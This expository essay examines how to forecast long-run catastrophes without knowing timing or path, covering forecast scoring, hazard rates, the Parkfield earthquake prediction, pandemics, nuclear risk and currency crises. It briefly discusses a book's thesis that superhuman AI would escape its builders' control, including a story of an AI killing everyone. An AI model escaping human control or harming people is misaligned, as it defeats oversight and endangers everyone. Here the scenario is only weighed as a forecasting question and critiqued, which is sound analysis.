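# Forecasting long-run catastrophe when the near term cannot be predicted

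## Whether, when and how: three different forecasts

Some forecasts concern very large catastrophes decades or centuries ahead, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or the loss of human control over AI. Researchers use the term existential catastrophe for the worst of these, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. People who warn of such an event often concede that they cannot predict when or how it would happen, yet they hold that it will happen, or that it will happen unless people change course. Seismologists and climate scientists routinely reason in much the same way.

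### Outcome, timing and path

Suppose someone drops an ice cube into a glass of hot water. "The ice will melt" is an outcome forecast, a claim about whether something will eventually happen or what end state a process will reach. "The ice will be gone in ninety seconds" is a timing forecast, and making it well requires knowing the weight of the ice and the temperature of the water. A path forecast is a claim about the steps leading to the outcome, such as which corner will melt first. A claim about where a given molecule will be in ten minutes would also be a path forecast, but nobody can predict that.

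The ice cube example comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of catastrophe from AI. Quirk quotes the passage at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares call a forecast such as the ice melting an "easy call" and one such as the molecule's position a "hard call". They write that "we know where almost all paths lead" in physical processes like this one.

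Someone who is good at one of these forecasts may be bad at another. A physics student is certain that an ice cube will melt but may be very bad at predicting when, while a bartender who has watched thousands of them melt can predict the time closely without knowing any theory of heat. The outcome is sometimes harder to predict than the timing, as when the law fixes the date of an election but the winner is uncertain.

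The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to foresee nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's companion website, points out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The same page follows the estimates on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, for the arrival of the first "truly general AI". The pooled date was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later, and 2033 a year after that. The timing forecast moved sixteen years earlier in two years, while the claim that such AI will arrive some day needed no revision. However, nothing that could have happened in those two years would have refuted that claim.

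The book's claim about the outcome is also separate from its account of the path. Its middle part is a story in which an AI becomes superintelligent (far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) and kills everyone. In *Resources for Part II*, also on the companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". Quirk worries that readers who find fault with its details will think they have answered the book's thesis. If the thesis concerns only the outcome, faults in those details don't refute it. The story can't count as evidence for the thesis either, however plausible each step seems, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told.

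### "Eventually", "by 2050" and "if someone does it"

An outcome forecast is most likely to be true when it has no date. The chance that something happens by 2100 is at least as high as the chance that it happens by 2050, and the chance that it ever happens is at least as high as either. A forecaster who says "eventually" also can't be proved wrong just because the event hasn't happened by a particular year.

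Such a forecast may still be useless. "This country will have another recession" is almost certainly correct, but it doesn't help a firm decide whether to open a factory next spring. The statement was just as correct ten years ago, and a firm that acted on it would never open a factory. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) quotes a harsher version of this point from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run some of the largest studies of forecasting: ten years out, political and economic forecasters can foresee little beyond the painfully obvious, such as "there will be conflicts".

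An undated forecast is useful when the right action is the same whatever the date. A homeowner in an earthquake zone should bolt the house to its foundation without waiting to learn the year of the earthquake. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about dangerous AI. They write that the date of the first atomic test would have been "very valuable information" in 1939, admit that they have no such date for dangerous AI, and argue that people have to act without one because a clear warning may never come. The argument is stronger for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Bolting down a house costs the same whether the earthquake comes in five years or fifty, but the losses from a worldwide halt to a technology grow with every year it lasts, so the date matters a good deal when considering a halt.

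A forecast with a date can still be imprecise. One forecast that Muehlhauser examined, made in 1964, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark it right or wrong without first deciding how accurate a "reliable" forecast must be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 requires no such decision.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) treat statements of the form "if X happens, then so will Y" as genuine but narrower predictions. They sort claims about AI into four classes, two of which are conditional: scenarios (if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to copy, mass unemployment follows) and plans (if someone scans a human brain and simulates the scan, the result is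 an AI). They put predictions of when AI will reach a milestone in a separate class, and find that experts have a poor record on these.

Two people can agree about how dangerous a machine would be and still give very different forecasts of disaster, because they disagree about whether it will be built. Suppose both think that a certain machine, once built, would cause a disaster with probability 90%. One puts the chance that anyone builds it by 2050 at 20%, the other at 100%. If we count only disasters from that machine and assume that any disaster would follow at once, the first person's forecast for 2050 is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and the second person's is 90%. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast of this kind. If governments heed the warning and nobody builds the machine, the forecast will never be tested.

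Conditional questions can also mislead the people who answer them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the usual wording mixes up how likely a society is to do X by some date with what would follow from doing it. In their example, if governments would adopt a steep carbon tax only after the damage was far advanced, most futures with the tax would be bad, and a forecaster could accurately link the tax to worse outcomes even though it helps. Karger et al. propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, everything else being equal. The same problem arises when asking how the world fares "if we build advanced AI by 2040", since the circumstances in which people would build it early may differ from those in which they would build it late.

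### Degrees of belief and how to score them

In all these examples, a probability is a degree of belief. A person who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Probabilities in this sense apply to events that can happen only once, such as a particular war, as well as to rolls of dice.

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. If it has rained on three days in ten at this time of year, 30% is a sensible first estimate, and today's clouds are a reason to adjust it. Choosing the comparable cases takes judgment, and for something new, the whole dispute can be about which cases are comparable.

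Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 50% chance, about fifty should occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or higher, it rained about half the time. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster had some skill, but the probabilities were too high.

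Brier's paper is better known for a way of turning a set of forecasts into a single score:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave possibility j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that possibility happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 2 for the worst possible one. Many later writers count only one of the two possibilities in a yes-or-no question, which halves every score. For a forecast of 70% rain and 30% no rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it stays dry.

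Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score under this rule. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance and reports it can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42. If the same person claims certainty in the hope of a perfect 0, the expected score is 0.3 × 2, or 0.60. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave the base rate of 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a wet day from a dry one, so calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Muehlhauser adds that people can look accurate by choosing easy questions. Anyone can be right that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years, or well calibrated about a coin. A score or a list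 of successful "easy calls" is therefore informative only when compared with how a simple method would have done on the same questions.

### Why the usual scoring fails for extinction

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that humans will be extinct by 2100. If humanity survives, an answer of 10% gets a Brier score of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, while an answer of zero gets a perfect 0. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Zero therefore gets the best score whenever the forecast can be scored, and the Brier score no longer rewards honest answers. Forecasters have noticed this. A half-joking comment on Metaculus, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reproduces, advises giving extinction the lowest probability the site allows. On Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* the pooled answer of 1,285 forecasters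 has stood at 1%. That answer may well be right, but the scoring gives no reason to think so.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that there may be no base rate for rare or unprecedented events, and for human extinction the only frequency people can ever observe is zero. Very small probabilities are also hard to score. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (1.96 and 2.00), although the second thought it ten times less likely. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually occurred. On that scale the two forecasters get −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who gave the event zero probability gets minus infinity. This is an improvement for disasters that leave survivors, but it doesn't help with extinction, because forecasts can be scored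 only if people survive.

There are substitutes for waiting until the outcome is known. In reciprocal scoring, proposed by Karger and colleagues, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams can learn within days how well they did on a question about 2050. The hope is that, if the teams cannot collude, each team's best guess at the other's answer will be its best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may still agree because they share a misconception. Another approach is to score forecasters on events along the way. *Save 2050* (2026) compares this to a futures exchange, where traders settle gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery.

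Scoring forecasts of intermediate events helps only if those events bear on the final outcome, and there is little evidence so far that they do. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed a 2022 tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved showed almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100, so the short-run scores did not show which long-run views deserved more trust.

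### Knowing the end without the middle

Forecasting accuracy normally falls as the time horizon grows. In Tetlock's studies, experts' forecasts had slipped some way toward chance by about five years out, though Muehlhauser thinks people often overstate the drop. Accuracy falls because errors accumulate when each stage depends on the one before, so a forecaster who can't predict the middle stages of such a process can't predict its end either. For example, a forecast that needs five things to go as expected, each with a 90% chance given those before it, has only a 59% chance of coming true.

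Anyone who claims to predict an outcome but not the events leading to it is claiming that the outcome is path-insensitive, meaning that it would follow from a wide range of starting points and intermediate events. Physics explains why this is true of the ice cube, and centuries of experiments support that explanation. A forecast about a society or a technology can't rely on an analogy with ice and needs its own reason to expect path-insensitivity.

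The demand became prominent with the argument over AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that the builders of superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. They decline to give a date or a path. A review in Lawfare replies that the thesis is unproven, because nobody has settled how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours lists several critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Whether endpoints really are easier to predict than what precedes them is now also disputed. Quirk agrees that nobody should build such a machine,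 but objects that the ice cube example suggests the confidence of a natural law. The book itself records an easy call that failed. In 1972 Vesna Vulović survived a plane crash that anyone would have predicted would kill her.

Five reasons could justify confidence about an end without knowledge of the middle:

- A small risk that recurs year after year adds up, so that an event unlikely in any one year can become likely over a century.
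- A trend that is heading for a fixed limit has to stop, even if nothing about the limit settles the day.
- Known forces can determine an average while the individual values stay chaotic, which is why one can promise that July in Paris will be warmer than January but not that a given afternoon will be dry.
- Many separate sequences of events can lead to the same end, so that closing off one of them leaves the others open.
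- A much stronger competitor in pursuit of a goal will usually reach it, by moves that the weaker side cannot foresee.

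## Small risks that add up: earthquakes, pandemics and nuclear war

If a river has a 1% chance of flooding a town in any given year, a resident can reasonably expect no flood this year or next. But someone who lives there for eighty years has a 55% chance of seeing at least one. Calculating this requires the yearly chance and some reason to think it will stay the same, but not a forecast of the weather over those decades.

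### From a yearly chance to a century

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the chance of reaching time t without the event. Getting through a further short interval dt means reaching t and then escaping a chance of h(t)dt:

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) dt)

So S shrinks at the rate h(t)S(t), which makes it an exponential, S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt). The chance of at least one event by time T is the remainder:

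P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the sum of the yearly hazards. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to 1 over a century, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The chance is below 100% because some centuries would contain two or three events and 37% would contain none. Over three centuries, the chance of at least one event is 95%.

A town can flood more than once, but extinction is an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left once entered. The same formula applies to both, but extinction happens only once, and nobody can learn from it. Safety can also be an absorbing state. Suppose a danger has a hazard of 1% a year, and each year people have a 2% chance of removing it for good. The disaster then comes first in only one case out of three, even though the hazard stays at 1% for as long as the danger lasts.

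Whether an event is certain to happen eventually depends on whether the added-up hazard grows without limit:

| Yearly hazard | Chance within a century | Chance ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, shrinking by 2% a year | 35% | 39% |
| 1% at first, 0.5% after 50 years, 0.33% after 100, and so on | 42% | 100% |
| Either 2% or zero, equally likely | 43% | 50% |

In the second row, the hazard starts at 1% a year and shrinks by 2% a year. Its sum over all future years is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, so the chance that the event ever happens is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵, or 39%. Someone who heard "1% a year" and concluded that the event would happen sooner or later would probably be wrong. In the third row, the hazard also shrinks, but slowly enough that its sum grows without limit, so the event is certain to happen eventually, though it takes almost 5,000 years to become 90% likely. A hundred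 years of observations could hardly distinguish the second row from the third.

### What quiet years show

The last row of the table describes a forecaster who is unsure whether a danger is real. The average hazard is 1%, as in the first row, but the probability over a century is 43% rather than 63%. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the danger doesn't exist, so the forecast can't rise above 50%, however long the period.

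Now suppose fifty years pass without the event. If the hazard is 2%, the chance of such a quiet stretch is e⁻¹, or 37%. If the hazard is zero, it is 100%. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's belief in the 2% hazard should fall from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 27%

and the forecast for the following century from 43% to 23%. The forecaster should not say that the event is "overdue". Nor should anyone call the danger refuted, since it would take almost 150 quiet years to bring the belief below 5%.

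Extinction complicates this update because survivors can only see a record without extinction, and philosophers disagree about how strongly that record suggests the risk is low.

Forecasters who underestimate a rare catastrophe can also have the better record for decades. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe, where some people say "about 0%". There is a 55% chance that nothing happens in the first thirty years, in which case the people who correctly said 2% would have the worse score. Their Brier score would be worse by only 0.0008 for each year without a catastrophe, and a single catastrophe after fifty years would give them the better total, though narrowly. A forecaster's score over a few decades is therefore weak evidence about a risk of this size.

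### Parkfield: a failed date

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast with 95% confidence that the next one would come around the start of 1988, give or take 5.2 years, and so before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved.

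The forecast had some basis in physics. The movement of the surrounding rock loads the fault by about 2.8 centimetres a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres of slip, which takes 21 years to build up again. Bakun and Lindh assumed that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed threshold. A smaller shock might set off the earthquake early, as they supposed had happened in 1934, but in their model the earthquake could not come late.

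Seismologists monitored the Parkfield site with lasers, strain gauges and seismometers. The earthquake had the forecast magnitude of 6, but it came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the forecast window had closed. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors even with that dense network, and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible.

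The 95% was less solid than it sounded. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) criticises Bakun and Lindh for leaving the 1934 earthquake out of their calculation because it came a decade too early for the pattern. The paper also argues that the window should have closed sooner, in October 1991, since everyone already knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't yet happened. In an endnote, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of their interval "extremely limited", because it rested on so few earthquakes. The note also puts the probability of an earthquake by spring 1993 at 67%, based on a separate analysis of long-term probabilities, and at 31%, based on a constant hazard of one earthquake per 21.9 years (1 − exp(−8.2/21.9)).

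Under a constant hazard, a gap as long as the 38 years from 1966 to 2004 has a chance of about 17%, so it would not have been surprising. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, likewise judge that a simple null hypothesis was enough to expect the 2004 event. They do not count it as a late success for the 1985 prediction, because it differed in character from the predicted earthquake and because an earthquake of roughly that description was fairly likely to happen by chance. Nearly every theory predicted another magnitude 6 earthquake near Parkfield, so its occurrence did little to support the theory of regular earthquakes.

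### California: probabilities without a date

Official forecasters now publish earthquake probabilities for thirty-year windows. Field, Biasi and colleagues describe the method behind the current California figures in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast*. They start with how fast each fault slips, estimated from satellite positioning and geological evidence, and look for long-run earthquake rates that would account for that slip. For each possible rupture, they then compare the time since the last earthquake with the average interval, because the theory of elastic rebound holds that the hazard drops after a large rupture and climbs again as stress builds. They also need a figure for how irregular the intervals are. On most faults nobody knows the date of the last earthquake, so they assume only that there has been none since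 1875.

The southern Mojave stretch of the San Andreas fault last ruptured in 1857. By 2014, the time since then was 2.3 times the average interval between ruptures. This raises the probability of a rupture within thirty years to 23%, about one and a half times what a constant hazard would give.

Field and colleagues repeat this for 5,760 combinations of assumptions and take a weighted average. A constant hazard gets 20% of the weight, partly because some of the experts involved regard elastic rebound as unverified. That weight, and those on the different versions of elastic rebound, came from an informal poll at a review meeting. The average probability of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within thirty years of 2014 is 72% for the San Francisco Bay Area and 53% for the southern San Andreas. For the southern San Andreas, the individual combinations give probabilities from 17% to 93%.

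Estimates for single faults have changed a lot. Between the previous official model and this one, the estimate for the Calaveras fault rose from 8% to 25%, and the estimate for the San Jacinto fell from 32% to 9%. The Bay Area total has been steadier. Two US Geological Survey fact sheets, *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* and *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?*, which covers the years to 2032, gave 70% and 62%. Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016) gave 72% in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*. No such earthquake had struck the region by September 2026. A 70% chance over thirty years, spread evenly, is a hazard of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of almost 27 years without such an earthquake is about one in three, so the lack of one so far is consistent with the forecast.

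That month, the Geological Survey raised the Bay Area figure to 74%. ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the increase to stress that kept building during another decade without a major earthquake. *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026) reports that the probability for the San Andreas fault rose from 21.9% to 25.5%. The seismologist Lucy Jones told ABC News that the timing was as uncertain as ever: "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow."

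Here quiet years raised the forecast, whereas fifty quiet years lowered the undecided forecaster's. Both updates are correct. If people know the mechanism and it builds up over time, the hazard rises with each quiet year. If they doubt that the mechanism exists, or that it works at the supposed rate, more quiet years should increase their doubt.

Biasi and Scharer (2019), in *The current unlikely earthquake hiatus at California's transform boundary paleoseismic sites*, found that no earthquake had broken the ground for a hundred years at any of the sites on California's main faults where geologists have dated prehistoric earthquakes. If earthquakes occur at a constant rate, the chance of so long a gap was about 0.3%, and the usual models in which stress builds up don't predict it either. Biasi and Scharer conclude that either the gap was a rare chance event or the models are incomplete. Morgan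 Page and colleagues at the US Geological Survey suggest that large earthquakes may come in clusters, with one fault setting off another. *How to Explain California's Recent Earthquake Hiatus*, from the Seismological Society of America, counts eight large ruptures on these faults between 1800 and 1918. If Page and colleagues are right, the past century was a lull between clusters, and the next large earthquake is not overdue. None of this is a reason to think the earthquakes have stopped, and Field (2015), in the forecast fact sheet *UCERF3*, calls damaging earthquakes "inevitable for California".

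Engineers can also act on such forecasts without knowing when an earthquake will strike. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) describes the older American rule, which started from the level of shaking that a site has a 2% chance of exceeding in fifty years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. Under the newer rule, engineers make a building strong enough that its chance of collapse is about 1% over an assumed life of fifty years. *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), from the federal earthquake safety programme NEHRP, explains how they calculate that chance. For each level of shaking, they combine how often it is likely to occur at the site with how likely it is to bring down a building of a given strength, and then add up the results. The change lowered the forces that designers must allow for by up to 30%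 in places such as coastal South Carolina, and raised them by about 20% around Sacramento.

### Pandemics: a short and uneven record

Nobody has a theory of pandemics comparable to the theory that stress builds up slowly on a fault before an earthquake, so forecasters have to estimate the yearly chance by counting past pandemics. Since 1900, two pandemics have each killed more than ten million people within about three years: the influenza that began in 1918 and Covid-19. Two in 127 years is a rate of 1.6% a year, which gives a 79% chance of at least one over a century.

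A rate estimated from two events is very uncertain. The standard 95% interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so the record is compatible with a risk of about 0.2% to 5.7% a year, or 17% to nearly 100% over a century. The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined. With a threshold of one million deaths, the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 also count, and the rate at least doubles. Including slower pandemics, such as HIV and the plague of the early twentieth century, would raise it further.

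A longer record would narrow the statistical interval, but it would include centuries when nobody had vaccines, antibiotics or clean water. In those centuries, a new disease also travelled only as fast as a ship, and no laboratory could alter a virus. The past rate is an average over conditions that no longer hold, and people can reasonably disagree about whether today's hazard is higher or lower. Part of the past hazard has certainly gone, because vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox in the wild in the 1970s.

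"There will be another severe pandemic" is still a reasonable outcome forecast, because animals continue to carry viruses that can infect people, and even the low end of the range adds up to a substantial chance over a few centuries. The count of past pandemics is much weaker evidence about a pandemic that would kill everyone, because none has ever happened and going from ten million deaths to eight billion means extrapolating far beyond the record.

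### Snow's ten years

In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. In his lecture *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he said scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough of the bombs, some would go off. He expected this to happen within ten years at most, and thought it didn't matter whether the cause was accident, folly or madness.

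The arithmetic is sound, but nobody had measured the chance that a weapon would go off by mistake. If that chance were one in a million a year for each of 10,000 weapons, the hazard would be 1% a year, and adding weapons or owners would raise it. A hazard of 1% a year gives less than a 10% chance of an explosion within a decade. To be 95% sure of one in that time, Snow needed a hazard of about 30% a year.

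No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945, so either Snow overestimated the hazard or the world was lucky. A decade without an explosion had a 5% chance if the hazard was 30% a year, and a 90% chance if it was 1%. Someone who was 90% sure of Snow's figure in 1960, and otherwise believed the hazard was 1%, should have been only about one-third sure of Snow's figure by 1970. Luck is not a serious explanation for the whole period to 2026, because the chance of no explosion would have been about one in 400 million if the hazard had stayed at 30%.

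The world may well have had a smaller amount of luck. With a hazard of 5% a year, it would still have had a 61% chance of getting through the 1960s unharmed. The Cuban missile crisis came only two years after the lecture. If there had been ten such crises, each with a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would be 35%, so avoiding it would be weak evidence of safety. Nobody knows what the chance was in any real crisis, and historians who study the close calls disagree about how close they were.

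Snow's forecast was also conditional, and the condition was only partly met. In the lecture, Snow estimated that a dozen or more states would need perhaps six years to equip themselves with fission and fusion bombs. By 1970 only five had openly tested a nuclear weapon. Governments had signed a partial test ban and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States had begun fitting coded locks to its own. From the mid-1980s, the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. A "statistical truth" about a set of weapons holds only while the risk stays the same, and people lowered the risk, partly because of warnings like Snow's.

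### When "sooner or later" is justified

Errors in estimating a hazard's annual probability matter less over long periods. The Geological Survey's four earthquake forecasts for the Bay Area ranged from 62% to 74% over thirty years. If those rates persist for a century, the probabilities rise to 96% and 99%. Doubt about whether a hazard exists at all matters much more, because it limits the forecast however long the period. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, the probability of disaster can't exceed 50%. A long-run forecast therefore depends first on establishing that the hazard is real, after which a rough estimate of its annual probability is enough.

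The hazard also has to persist. The plates along the San Andreas fault have been moving for millions of years, which is evidence that the earthquake hazard there will continue. Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, and in that time the number of weapons, the number of owners and the safeguards have all changed. A forecaster who says that nuclear war is bound to happen eventually is therefore predicting that no future government or treaty will reduce the hazard fast enough to keep the cumulative risk small.

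The argument fails most often because people respond to the risk. Californians can't slow the plates, so it is safe to predict that a great earthquake will happen sooner or later. It is not safe to predict that a particular building will eventually collapse, because engineers chose its strength to make collapse unlikely during its life. People learned how to do that largely from earlier earthquakes and the buildings that fell in them. They could not learn that way from an absorbing state such as extinction, so any response would have to come before the first event.

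## Trends that cannot continue: currency crises, financial crashes and resource limits

A household that spends more than it earns by drawing on savings must eventually stop, because the savings will run out. In January 1986 the economist Herbert Stein, who had chaired President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, told a committee of the US Congress that "if something cannot go on forever it will stop". According to Barry Popik's *If something cannot go on forever, it will stop*, a history of the saying, Stein was answering people who thought the government had to take steps to end the country's balance-of-payments deficit, perhaps at once. Stein forecast an outcome without saying when or how the trend would stop. A household could stop overspending by going bankrupt or just by cancelling a holiday.

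Rudi Dornbusch, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Frontline's *Dr. Rudi Dornbusch*, an interview about Mexico for American television, that a crisis takes much longer to come than people think and then happens much faster than they expect. In Mexico, he said, "it took forever and then it took a night". The government had held the peso steady against the dollar to bring down inflation, which made imports cheap and produced a huge trade deficit. In 1993 Dornbusch showed President Carlos Salinas charts of how the same policy had gone in Chile. Salinas accepted the comparison and meant to devalue after the summer, but never did, and the peso collapsed in December 1994. Dornbusch had foreseen the outcome, but he told Frontline that saying it will happen "is not enough", because investors who earn good interest while they wait need to know when.

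### How a currency peg runs out

A central bank that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for foreign money at a fixed rate, and holds reserves of dollars or other currencies to keep that promise. Paul Krugman's 1979 paper *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* explains why the promise can fail suddenly. In the model, the government prints money to cover a budget deficit while the central bank defends the peg.

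At a fixed exchange rate and steady prices, people want to hold only a certain amount of the local currency. When the government issues more, they swap the excess for dollars at the central bank. The bank therefore loses a peso's worth of reserves for every new peso. Its reserves are finite, so the fixed rate can't last if the government keeps issuing money.

Investors who see this coming plan to sell the currency just before the reserves run out, because it will start to lose value once the peg ends. But if they all sell then, the reserves run out sooner, which gives each of them a reason to sell earlier still. The reasoning repeats until it reaches the earliest date on which an attack can succeed, and on that date investors buy all the remaining reserves at once. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) points out that a country can therefore lose billions in days without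 any investor being irrational or manipulating the market.

This explains why crises are fast, but not why they are late. In the model, the crisis comes sooner than dividing the reserves by the deficit would suggest. Real crises come late because governments put them off. Dornbusch (2002), in *A Primer on Emerging-Market Crises*, sees no firm rule about timing, but observes that crises tend to follow elections, since creditors expect a government to do almost anything to hold out until the vote. Dornbusch wrote that a massive loan from the International Monetary Fund in late 2000 had postponed Argentina's fiscal crisis "until further notice". Argentina defaulted about a year later, in December 2001, and gave up its peg the following month.

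### Calculating the date of the attack

The economists Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified Krugman's model so that a formula gives the date of the attack. *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) sets out the derivation. The money in circulation equals the central bank's reserves, R, plus its lending to the government, D, which grows by μ a year. While the peg holds, total money stays constant, so R falls by μ a year.

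After an attack, R is zero and the currency floats. Let s be the price of a dollar in pesos. People hold more pesos when prices are high and fewer when the peso is losing value, so that

D = βs − α(ds/dt)

where α and β are positive constants. With D growing steadily, the solution is s = D/β + αμ/β². Economists call this the shadow exchange rate, the price that a dollar would have if the reserves were already gone. It rises steadily as the government borrows.

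The attack comes when the shadow rate reaches the pegged rate. Before that, anyone who bought up the reserves would be paying more for dollars than they would fetch once the peso floated. Afterwards, buying them would bring an instant profit, and some investor would have moved earlier to take it. Setting the two rates equal, with initial reserves R₀, gives the date of the attack:

t* = (R₀ − αμ/β)/μ = R₀/μ − α/β

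The term R₀/μ is how long the reserves would last if nobody attacked, and α/β is how much sooner the attack comes. The second term is large when people sharply cut their money holdings as interest rates rise.

Suppose a country has 200 billion pesos in circulation and reserves worth 60 billion, and that α/β is two years, so each extra percentage point of interest makes people hold 2% less money. If the government prints 10 billion pesos a year, the reserves would last six years without an attack, but the attack comes after four, when 20 billion are left. The peso then begins to fall by 5% a year, interest rates rise by five points, and people want to hold 10% less money, so they exchange 20 billion pesos for the remaining reserves.

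| New money per year | Reserves would last | Attack comes after | Reserves left at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 12 years | 10 years | 10 billion |
| 10 billion | 6 years | 4 years | 20 billion |
| 20 billion | 3 years | 1 year | 40 billion |
| 30 billion | 2 years | No time at all | 60 billion |

The peg breaks in every row, but the date varies by ten years. We can forecast the break if we know that the printing will continue and that the reserves are limited. The date depends on three quantities, one of which (α/β) is hard to measure. If α/β were one year instead of two, the attack in the second row would come after five years.

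### When investors' expectations decide the outcome

The government in Krugman's model keeps printing money whatever happens, and the central bank sells dollars until it has none. Real governments can also raise interest rates, cut spending or borrow more reserves. In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld (1994) therefore asks how much economic harm a government will accept to keep its peg. The answer depends partly on what investors expect. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest to hold the currency, which makes the government's debt more expensive and may make devaluing the better choice.

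Suppose a government will bear costs of up to 10 units to save its peg. Defending it costs 4 if investors trust the peg and 14 if they don't, so the peg survives if they expect it to and falls if they don't. A stronger country with costs of 2 and 8 would survive any panic, and a weaker one with costs of 11 and 20 would devalue even if everyone trusted its peg. Krugman and colleagues describe the same three ranges and note that the width of the middle one is an empirical question. In that range, someone who knew everything about a country's finances still couldn't say whether it would have a crisis. An earlier paper, Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986), showed that even a peg that could have lasted permanently may break down.

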